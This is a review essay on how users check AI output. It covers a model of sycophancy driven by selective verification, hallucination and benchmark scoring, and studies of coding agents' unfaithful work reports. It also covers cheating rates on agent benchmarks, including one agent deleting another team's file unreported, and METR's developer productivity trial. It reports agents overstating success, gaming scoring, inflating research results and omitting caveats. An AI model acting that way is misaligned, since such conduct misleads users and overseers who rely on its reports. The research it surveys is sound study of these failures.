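A respondent to the German-speaking survey wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." This is a natural way to use limited time, but it means that answers matching what the user already believed get less scrutiny. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows mathematically that this habit can give an AI company a reason to make its assistant sycophantic. This happens in the paper's model even though nobody rewards agreement, whereas explanations based on training usually assume that someone does, such as a rater who prefers agreeable answers.

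Suppose a shopkeeper expects her sales to fall by about 10% if she raises her prices, and she asks an assistant how much they would fall. Under the model's assumptions, the company shares her prior belief, and the true figure does follow a bell curve centered on 10%.

The assistant also has its own evidence, which is right on average but noisy. An honest assistant starts from the prior and moves a fraction β of the way toward its evidence. Cheng and Reshidi call β the assistant's precision. If β is close to 1, the evidence is so good that the prior hardly matters.

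The company advertises a precision of β<sub>H</sub>, based on the tasks its assistant does best. The shopkeeper does not know whether the precision in her domain is only β<sub>L</sub>. If β<sub>H</sub> is 0.9, β<sub>L</sub> is 0.5 and the evidence points to a fall of 20%, an assistant as good as advertised would answer 19%, and an honest but weaker one would answer 15%. Better assistants therefore give answers further from what the user expected, on average, so an answer close to that expectation is a slight hint of weakness.

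The company wants the shopkeeper to believe that the assistant is as reliable on her question as it is on the advertised tasks. The company can't adjust each answer individually, so it chooses a policy in advance for turning the weaker assistant's honest estimates into answers, and she knows the policy. Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the prior than the honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. After seeing the answer, she may check it, which reveals the true figure.

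Write *t* for the distance between the honest estimate and the prior, *r* for the distance between the answer and the prior, and α for the probability that she checks the answer. The company then does best by minimizing a loss with three parts:

Loss = mismatch + D<sub>0</sub> × E[α] + E[α(*r* − *t*)²] / 2*v*<sub>H</sub>

- The mismatch measures how much the spread of the assistant's answers differs from the spread of answers at the advertised precision. (Formally, it is the relative entropy between the two distributions.) It counts against the company even if nobody checks, because the user knows how often each kind of assistant gives each kind of answer.
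- The second part is the average damage that one check does to the assistant's reputation when its answers are honest, D<sub>0</sub>, multiplied by how often the user checks. Even honest answers from a weaker assistant tend to land farther from the truth.
- The third part is the additional damage when a check exposes an answer that the company has moved away from the honest estimate. It grows with the square of the distance moved. Here *v*<sub>H</sub> is the uncertainty that remains after an answer of the advertised precision, so distortion costs more when the advertised standard is high.

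### What one check costs the company

The damage from a single check depends only on the two precisions:

D<sub>0</sub> = ½(*k* − 1 − ln *k*), where *k* = (1 − β<sub>L</sub>) / (1 − β<sub>H</sub>)

The ratio *k* is the uncertainty that remains after the weaker assistant's answer, divided by the uncertainty that remains after an answer at the advertised precision. In the shopkeeper's case, *k* is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, so D<sub>0</sub> is ½(5 − 1 − 1.61), or about 1.2.

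This number is the average fall in the logarithm of the odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. A fall of 1.2 divides the odds by about 3.3. If the shopkeeper began by thinking there was a 50% chance that the assistant was as good as advertised, a fall of that size would lower her estimate to about 23%.

The higher the precision a company advertises, the more each check can expose the assistant. If the company had advertised a precision of 0.6, *k* would be 1.25 and D<sub>0</sub> only about 0.01. At 0.99, *k* would be 50 and D<sub>0</sub> about 22.5, so one check would expose the assistant almost beyond doubt.

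### When the company flatters and when it exaggerates

Cheng and Reshidi first prove that honest answers are never the company's best policy, however users check. Distorting an honest answer slightly in the right direction reduces the first two parts of the loss roughly in proportion to the size of the distortion. The third part rises only with the square of that size, so a small enough distortion lowers the total loss.

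If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the best policy is to exaggerate. The second part of the loss is then the same whatever the company does, so it concentrates on imitating the bolder answers of a better assistant. It multiplies every honest estimate's distance from the prior by the same factor, which shrinks as checking becomes more frequent but never reaches 1. Cheng and Reshidi's formulas give these results for the shopkeeper's question, where the honest answer is 15%:

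| Share of answers users check | Factor | Answer the company prefers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 16.7% |
| A quarter | 1.17 | 15.8% |
| All | 1.07 | 15.3% |

The result changes if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Each check costs the company D<sub>0</sub> on average, even when the answer is honest, so the company has a reason to keep answers near the user's prior, where they draw fewer checks. The company also still wants to imitate a bolder assistant, which favors answers further from the prior. If checking rises enough with surprise, avoiding checks matters more for at least some answers, and the best policy moves those answers toward what the user already believed.

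How much is enough? Cheng and Reshidi give a simple sufficient condition for users who check expected answers at a rate *a* and whose checking rises steeply toward certainty as answers become more surprising. The best policy is sycophantic for some answers whenever

D<sub>0</sub>(1 − *a*) > ½ ln(β<sub>H</sub> / β<sub>L</sub>)

For the shopkeeper's assistant, the right-hand side is about 0.29, so the condition holds if users check fewer than about 75% of the answers that match their expectations, which seems easy to meet. If the company had advertised a precision of only 0.6, the condition would fail even if users never checked those answers.

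The same policy can be sycophantic in some answers and exaggerate in others. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, β<sub>L</sub> is 0.3, β<sub>H</sub> is 0.97 and the probability of a check rises from zero for a fully expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one. The best policy is sycophantic for the 85% or so of the assistant's estimates that are nearest to the prior. It exaggerates the rest, because beyond that point bolder answers are barely more likely to be checked.

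Across topics, a bigger gap between an assistant's advertised and actual precision does not always mean more sycophancy. Sycophancy becomes more widespread as the advertised precision rises, but it fades when the assistant is almost as good as advertised, because the company has little to hide. It also fades when the assistant is very weak in the user's domain. Its honest answers would then be so close to the prior that they would reveal its weakness, so the company has to spread them out.

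If the model is right, a developer could remove every reward for agreement from training and still have a reason to build a sycophantic assistant. Cheng and Reshidi also conclude that no way of checking makes the assistant honest, because when users check every answer equally, it exaggerates instead of flattering them. In the example, though, the exaggeration is small when users check everything, and a user who checks learns the true figure.

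### Testing the model's assumptions

The user in the model knows the company's policy, but real users do not. Cheng and Reshidi have a good argument that companies set a policy in advance, since they decide during training how an assistant turns what it has learned into answers, but this does not show that users know the policy. A user who knew both the policy and that she had the weaker assistant could work out the honest estimate from the answer, because the policy never changes the order of the estimates. In the model, the user is misled only because she does not know which assistant she has.

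In the model, the prior belief is also well founded, so moving an answer toward it is partly good statistics. Many beliefs that people bring to an AI assistant are less well founded. A tenant who hopes that a lease allows early termination, or a programmer who is sure that faulty code is clean, may have no good basis for the belief. The model does not cover what an assistant should do when a belief is wrong.

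The answers in Cheng and Reshidi's model are estimates on a scale, but many questions to AI assistants call for a yes or a no. Cheng and Reshidi point to an older model of the news media by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which a source reports one of two possibilities and the audience already thinks one of them is more likely. In that model, concern for reputation pushes a weak source toward what its audience expects, even without selective checking. The pressure to agree could therefore be stronger for a question like "is this code right?" than in Cheng and Reshidi's model.

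The model takes users' checking habits as given. An appendix covers when it would be rational to check surprising answers more often. Surprising answers are more likely to come from the better assistant, so a user who cares only about accuracy should check them slightly less. Checking them more makes sense if an error does the user more harm the more surprising the answer is, and if that harm rises fast enough. An employee who is blamed for errors only after departing from the usual practice is in this position.

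The survey by Ryser and colleagues partly supports the assumption, since several respondents said they checked answers that looked wrong or strange. But a quarter said they checked according to how much an error would matter. A student who verifies everything for a university essay and nothing for a trivia question checks at a constant rate within each kind of task, and the model predicts exaggeration for users like that.

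Users in the model don't change their habits in response to the company's policy either. If people realized that the answers they liked were the most likely to be shaded, they might start checking those. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment suggests that people already allow for some flattery when they weigh advice, but it did not measure whether they also check more.

Cheng and Reshidi do not fit their model to any data. They cite a benchmark by Çelebi and colleagues, in which AI models adopted a self-described expert's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This result fits a theory in which sycophancy varies by topic, but it also fits many other explanations, including that the models knew the mathematics better. Exaggeration, in which an assistant pushes its answers away from what users expect, would be stronger evidence, because an assistant that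 had merely learned to please its raters would have no obvious reason to do it. An experiment could train otherwise identical assistants on feedback from two groups of users, one checking at random and the other checking only surprising answers, and compare how far the assistants' answers moved toward or away from the users' beliefs.

Even if the incentive is real, a single user cannot remove it by checking more evenly, because the company bases its policy on how its users behave in general. She can, however, pick some answers at random to check, so that the ones she hoped for get the same scrutiny as the rest.

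## Invented facts and false reports of finished work

An assistant can invent an answer even when the user has no opinion for it to agree with. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A user could not have recognized any of them as wrong from the answer alone, and the same is true of the invented case citations that some lawyers have filed in court.

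### Why models guess

Developers first train a model to imitate a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces errors even if the text contains none. A model can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday has little basis for picking the right date over the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

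The proof compares producing statements with judging them. It treats the model as a judge that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tests this judge on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. Then, approximately:

rate of errors in what the model produces ≥ 2 × rate of errors in what it judges

The approximation is good when a question has many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities roughly match the training text. A judge that could only guess at random whether a birthday was correct would be wrong half the time, so nearly every birthday the model produced would be wrong.

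A model could avoid making things up by saying "I don't know". Developers tune models after the first stage of training, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how the field scores its benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. The nine include SWE-bench, where a coding agent gets a point only if its change to a program passes the tests.

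The argument shows which strategy the tests reward, but the paper does not measure how far companies train their models toward those tests. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the scoring explanation alongside two others, and all three could be right. One is a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other is human raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

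### What a guess leaves to the user

Suppose two assistants can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and is right one time in five. The guesser ranks higher, with 76 correct answers to 70.

A user of the candid assistant has 30 questions to look up. A user of the guesser has 24 wrong answers and, unless they look odd, must check all 100 to find them. The guesser gets six more answers right, but its user may have to do 70 more checks. If neither user checks anything, the guesser passes on 24 errors and the candid assistant none. Six more right answers may justify 24 errors in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer does no harm, but they don't for drug doses.

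### When the user reads a report instead of the work

Few users follow every step a coding agent takes. Most read the agent's report instead, which can misdescribe correct work or hide errors. A report is unfaithful if the records of the agent's work contradict it or do not support it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a user whose program kept failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added code to create them and reported that this ensured the tables would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its code only after it was challenged. The code discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so it had created no tables.

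The agent had changed the code, so a user who checked just for the change would have been satisfied. Only a restart exposed the false claim.

### How often reports are unfaithful

Yang and colleagues used *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. They sampled 500 sessions at random and took at most one report from each, which gave them 435 reports of actual work. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and command records that preceded it, and a second verified the judgments.

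Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The percentages published for a later part of the study work out to 484 unfaithful claims among the 2,356 that the researchers could settle, or about one in five.

Some of the 484 may have been true, because a claim also counted as unfaithful if it went beyond what the records established, though a missing test alone was not enough. When evidence was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved but kept the report in the total, which lowers the figure. They present 37% as a description of their sample, and it would be unwise to apply it to a company's private code. The developers were early adopters who had all chosen to publish their logs, and sessions whose output they abandoned may have left no log.

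To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues turned to different cases, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. They classified 339 such claims, some under more than one heading:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done." |
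| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent said a tool prints no completion message in a trial run, and the user produced a trial run with the message in it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the previous version. |

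These shares depend on what users notice. Users who try a repair that does not work will discover that the assistant overstated its success, but they may never notice a wrong explanation of why something broke. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims.

In many of these cases the agent had done real work, with the usual signs of careful work. The 225 tests did pass, and the service was healthy. But the user needed to know whether those results applied to what they had asked for.

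### Sorting out a false claim

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened in 286 cases after users objected. Handling the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. A tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. About 40% of users' messages during this work expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions.

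The 12.71 minutes measure the agent's time rather than the user's. The clock ran while the agent was replying or running commands, and it stopped between the agent's output and the user's next message. Users do most of their checking in those gaps, when they read the reply, restart the server, look through the code and write an objection. The user may also have been doing something else while the clock ran. If each of the 4.3 turns took the user two minutes of reading, testing and typing (another invented figure), the total would be nearly nine minutes, none of it included in the 12.71.

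Not all of the follow-up work results from the false report, either. In the case of the wrong repository, much of it went into delivering the changes to the right one, which the agent would have had to do anyway. The false report added work for the user, who had to notice that something was wrong and persuade the agent to look. The 286 cases also include only problems that somebody caught. If nobody challenges a false claim, the follow-up time is zero and the burden falls on whoever relies on the work later, possibly another agent that reads the old report to check the work's status.

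### Whether false reports are becoming more common

The best evidence on the trend is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. It used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. Agents inaccurately reported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common.

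Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose. But the number of episodes of all kinds per user message fell, so users did not necessarily encounter more false reports. Command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger pieces of work, also became more common in the later months, and self-reporting problems make up a larger share of episodes there (26.66%) than in code-editor sessions (20.36%). Within each type of session, the share rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

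It is unclear whether the problem is growing. Tang and colleagues counted only what developers objected to in the conversation, and developers who delegate more may notice fewer problems. The 435 reports studied by Yang and colleagues give a single snapshot, so they cannot show a trend. The two studies are also not fully independent, because both draw on *SWE-chat* and the 339 classified claims came from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labeled.

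Tang and colleagues found that, among problems whose resolution appeared in the logs, 91.49% were resolved only after the developer pushed back, and agents corrected themselves in about 3%. But the researchers identified the problems by looking for developers' objections, so a high figure was almost guaranteed. The data would not include a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone complained.

### Differences between models

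How much a user has to check also depends on which agent did the work. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. One test measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, nearly 80 times the lowest.

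Cheating here means taking a shortcut that looks like success without doing the job properly, such as tampering with the scoring. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Cheating is a different failing from inaccurate reporting, since an agent can cheat and admit it, or do honest work and describe it carelessly. But both leave the user with work that looks finished and isn't. The rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a user's own work, because they depend on the 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose. They are better evidence that cheating can be reduced, since the best models have low rates.

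Low cheating rates on short tasks may not carry over to long, open-ended ones. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training AI models. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real gain.

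The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye say that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but the researchers had to check every result themselves and conclude that this undercuts the value of using AI for research. The test covered one research problem, and newer models have since come out. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by rebuilding part of the human method, apparently from its training data, without saying so.

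### Rewarding "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks so that guessing stops paying. Each question would come with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a model whose chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

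This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model does best by answering only when it is more confident than the threshold. With *t* at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. The guesser in the earlier example would then score 76 − 24 = 52, and the candid assistant would win with 70.

The proposal will work only if the people who run influential benchmarks adopt it and models can tell when they are likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites some evidence that they can, from work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models judged their own chances of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Web search helps with missing facts, but ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. When an assistant says "I don't know", the user still has to find the answer. The admission saves the user some work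 by showing where to look, but it would save very little if the assistant said it too often.

The equivalent for agents would be credit for honestly reporting that a job is unfinished. Tang and colleagues suggest that current training may reward working code and confident claims that the work is done more than accurate reporting, because the accuracy of a report is harder to measure. Nobody has tested this explanation yet.

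### Tying claims to records

An agent's records of its commands and their results let people check its report without redoing the work. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report name the version of the work each claim concerns, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim and what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and told the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. To report faithfully, the agent would have had to say that the plugin had started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program.

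They have not tested whether such reports lead people to better decisions. The reports would take longer to read, and a record can be real without supporting the claim next to it. Scoring agents only on the absence of false claims would also encourage them to say less. That matters because much of what made the write-ups in the Epoch AI test misleading was what they left out.

Software can do part of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report, compare each with the agent's records and give a verdict with the evidence for it. It looks specifically for the kinds of false claim in the table above. They compared it with the same model, given the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the plain question 80.42% on macro-F1, a measure that combines how many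 problems a method catches with how often its alarms are right, and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| False alarms, among 1,872 faithful claims | 42 | 78 |

A user who trusted FaithDetector completely would check 463 flagged claims instead of 2,356 and would miss 63 unfaithful claims, spread over at most 15% of the 409 reports in the comparison. Even the plain question, which takes almost no effort, catches well over half of the problems.

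The detector may do worse in everyday use. Yang and colleagues scored it against their own judgments, which they acknowledge may share its errors. Some of its alarms are pedantic. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent had not confirmed that the file was there, though such installations normally create it. The researchers also warn that training agents to satisfy an imperfect detector could teach them to evade it.

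Also, FaithDetector only checks whether the agent's report matches the records. An agent can accurately describe a program that is badly designed or that the user did not want. A person still has to check what the agent made, unless software can do so, as with machine-checked proofs.

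## The trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers, and its follow-up

A timed experiment can measure net time saved, as long as the clock runs until the work is fit to use. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and a follow-up with newer ones suggests a time saving, though its size is very uncertain.

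### Real tasks, assigned by coin flip

Sixteen developers took part, all regular contributors to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). On average they had worked on their project for five years. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and tried to break up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on that task. If AI was allowed, the developer could use any AI tool or none; otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

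Settling the tasks in advance guards against a common problem in measuring productivity. An AI assistant may write more lines of code to do the same job, and a developer using one may split a change into several pull requests, so a study that counts lines or pull requests would record either as a gain. In this trial the job was the same whether or not AI was allowed, although developers had some freedom over how much to do. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, a difference that could be due to chance. But the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the rest, so bigger tasks do not seem to explain the slowdown.

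Most developers worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and coding agent. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time but are far behind those of late 2026.

The developers reported their own active working time, which included understanding the task, writing and testing the code, submitting a pull request and making any changes a reviewer asked for. The reported time therefore covered the developer's own checking and repair, but not the reviewer's time, the days a pull request might wait for a review, or any trouble a missed error caused later. The projects had strict standards, and according to Becker and colleagues, the changes these projects accept rarely contain mistakes. The result is therefore a fairly good measure of the developer's net time saved, but not of everyone's.

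### Why the raw gap was 34%

On average, the tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer than the others, partly because they happened to be slightly harder. Before the tasks were randomly assigned, the developers had forecast how long each would take without AI. Their forecasts averaged 116 minutes for the tasks that ended up in the AI group and 106 minutes for the rest, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

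To correct for this, the researchers fitted the following equation to the 246 tasks:

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time the task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The developers made their forecasts before they knew which tasks they could use AI on, so *F* can serve as a measure of difficulty. β then compares tasks of equal forecast difficulty, and a short formula turns it into a percentage:

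change in time = *e*<sup>β</sup> − 1

A β of about 0.17 gives the reported 19%. Working in logarithms makes the effect proportional, so AI adds the same percentage to short and long tasks. It also stops a few very long tasks from dominating the average.

The AI group's tasks were forecast to be about 1.09 times (116/106) as hard as the other group's. Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 as a rough adjustment for difficulty leaves a slowdown of about 22%. The use of logarithms may account for most of the remaining difference between 22% and 19%.

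The confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the true effect on these developers could have been close to nothing or about twice the estimate. Uncertainty about other developers is greater still, because only 16 people did the 246 tasks. The estimate does hold up under different ways of calculating it:

- Using the length of the screen recordings instead of the developers' own records gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from their records of the same tasks.
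- Leaving out developers who failed to complete some of their assigned tasks gave 21%.
- About 12% of the tasks had not been through review when the study ended. Extreme assumptions about how much work they still needed moved the estimate to 14% in one direction and 23% in the other.

About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. The researchers checked 54 recordings of tasks meant to be done without AI and found three cases where the developer had used it anyway, too few to matter much. However, the developers knew which condition they were in and chose the order of their tasks. If they did the tasks without AI when they had more energy, tiredness could explain some of the slowdown, although none of them reported doing this.

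### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. At the end of the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. By their estimate, a job that took 100 minutes without AI took about 80 with it, but it actually took about 119. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting an average saving of 39% and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%.

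The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take tracked the actual times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 both with AI and without it. They were wrong about whether AI saved them time overall, but they had some idea of where it would help. On tasks where they forecast a saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down, and the smaller the saving they forecast, the greater the slowdown.

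One reason may be that a developer does each task only once and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Another is that work with AI can be easier without being faster. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and another admitted to not really thinking about some of the problems, though a third developer noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. They may have been right to, since completion times don't measure how tiring the work is. But these developers misjudged the effect of AI even after weeks of recording how long their tasks took, so estimates from people who have kept no records deserve even less confidence.

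### How much of the time went on checking

The developers usually recorded their screens, which shows where some of their time went. People who knew how to program watched 143 hours of the recordings and labeled what the developer was doing, to within about ten seconds. The researchers discarded recordings that were faulty or disagreed with the developer's own times. In the 44 remaining recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it.

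Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that the AI in Cursor generated. They often reviewed, tested or edited the code before rejecting it, and then either tried another prompt or gave up. One spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem before discarding its code and doing the job by hand. All the developers said they had to modify the code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line of it.

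Applying these percentages to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI gives:

| | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Total with AI allowed | 119 |
| Reviewing and cleaning up AI output (9%) | about 11 |
| Waiting for AI output (4%) | about 5 |
| Everything else | about 103 |

If the time labeled as reviewing and cleaning were removed and nothing else changed, the task would still take 108 minutes. Without the waiting time as well, it would take about 103. The labeled checking alone therefore cannot explain the slowdown.

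Checking is a smaller part of the added work than "11 minutes out of 19" suggests, because AI also saved some time. Developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing and sitting idle. If writing and searching took 20 minutes less (an invented figure), the other activities must have taken 39 minutes more to produce a net increase of 19 minutes. The 11 minutes labeled as checking would then be 28% of the added work.

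However, the labels probably miss much of the checking, because they describe what a developer was doing and not why. Running the project's tests was labelled "running tests" whether a person or an AI had written the code. Reading nearby files to see if the AI's change fitted in could count as "reading code", and asking again after a bad answer could count as "writing prompt". One developer complained that the AI had made "some weird changes in other parts of the code" that took time to find and remove, and the 9% may include little of that time.

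Only testing and reading beyond what developers do for their own code counts as extra time spent because of AI. The recordings cannot show how long this hidden checking took, but if it added another 8 minutes to a 100-minute task, total checking time would equal the 19-minute loss.

The labeled recordings are not a representative sample. The labelers started with the shorter ones, and many developers did not record small changes they made after a review. Those changes took 15 minutes on average with AI allowed and 9 minutes without. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the recordings would tend to miss this extra repair time. Developers used no AI in about 16% of the recordings, so checking may have taken a somewhat larger share of the time in the rest.

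An older study of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, used labels that better captured hidden checking. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing and thinking. A programmer looking back knows whether a pause was for checking or planning, which an outside observer has to guess. The programmers spent more than a fifth of their time checking Copilot's suggestions. But Copilot also interrupted them with frequent small suggestions, so the higher figure may be partly due to the tool.

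### Why these developers were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed:

- **Too much faith in AI.** Developers were free to work without AI on any task. A developer who had realized that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, but they thought it was helping.
- **Knowing the project well.** AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. On unfamiliar ones it could be a great help. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) estimated that AI had saved three hours.
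- **Large, complex projects.** Developers said that the AI coped badly with big files and large changes. One thought that it had introduced as many errors as it fixed.
- **Unreliable output.** Developers rejected more than half of what the AI generated and spent time checking and cleaning up the rest.
- **Unwritten knowledge.** The AI did not know, for example, that a certain line of code had to stay so that the program would keep working with old data. A developer compared it to a new contributor.

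Only the fourth of these is directly about checking, but a developer's familiarity with the project also affects whether checking is worth the time. A developer who could write a piece of code in ten minutes gains little from an assistant whose version takes eight minutes to check. Such developers are also among the most likely to notice a mistake, so the people who are best at checking may save the least time by using AI.

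The evidence for the explanations is only suggestive, because the trial was too small to test them separately. For nine other possible explanations, the evidence was mixed or unclear. One of these nine was that the developers needed more practice with Cursor. They got no faster over their first 50 hours of using it. The one developer who had used it for longer worked faster with AI, but one person is not enough to show that practice was the reason.

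The researchers do not claim that their developers represent most software work, and they say the results are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected the results to change as tools improved. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main part of a task right on their own, but they left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules.

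### What earlier trials timed

Earlier trials had found that AI made programmers faster. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Paradis and colleagues found a 21% gain in a trial at a large company. Both trials used pre-2025 AI tools on tasks created for the experiment.

Peng and colleagues asked 95 developers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript that would pass a set of automatic tests, which the developers could see. Two of the four researchers worked at GitHub, which makes Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, notes that this single two-hour exercise produced the most-repeated productivity number in the literature it covers. The AI had probably learned from many similar programs. More importantly for the burden of checking, the job was done once the tests passed, and nobody had to decide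 whether the code suited an existing project or would be easy to maintain. The 56% is therefore closer to gross time saved than to net time saved on ordinary work.

In METR's trial, the developers had to satisfy themselves and then a reviewer. Most of the slowdown came before anyone else had looked at the code, since the changes made after review added only six more minutes with AI than without, on tasks that took about two hours on average. Running the clock for longer therefore doesn't explain the opposite result, and the standard the code had to meet probably matters more. The developers' knowledge of their projects also differed greatly between the trials. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time with the same tools, so we can't say how much each contributed.

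Several larger studies measured output instead of time. In field experiments at companies, Cui and colleagues found that developers with AI produced 26% more pull requests. The experiments avoided artificial tasks, but a count of pull requests does not measure how long anyone spent checking them, and it rises if developers split their work into smaller pieces.

According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), earlier productivity studies examined a first generation of tools, which complete code or answer questions in a chat. METR's trial only partly fits this description, because developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, though agents at that time needed much closer supervision than later ones. Differences in tools, tasks and measures make the headline percentages hard to compare. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*,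 Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants, while a single study typically uses five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence does not justify a simple answer for every context.

### The follow-up and the developers who refused to work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers consider its results unreliable. The study covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones than before. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial.

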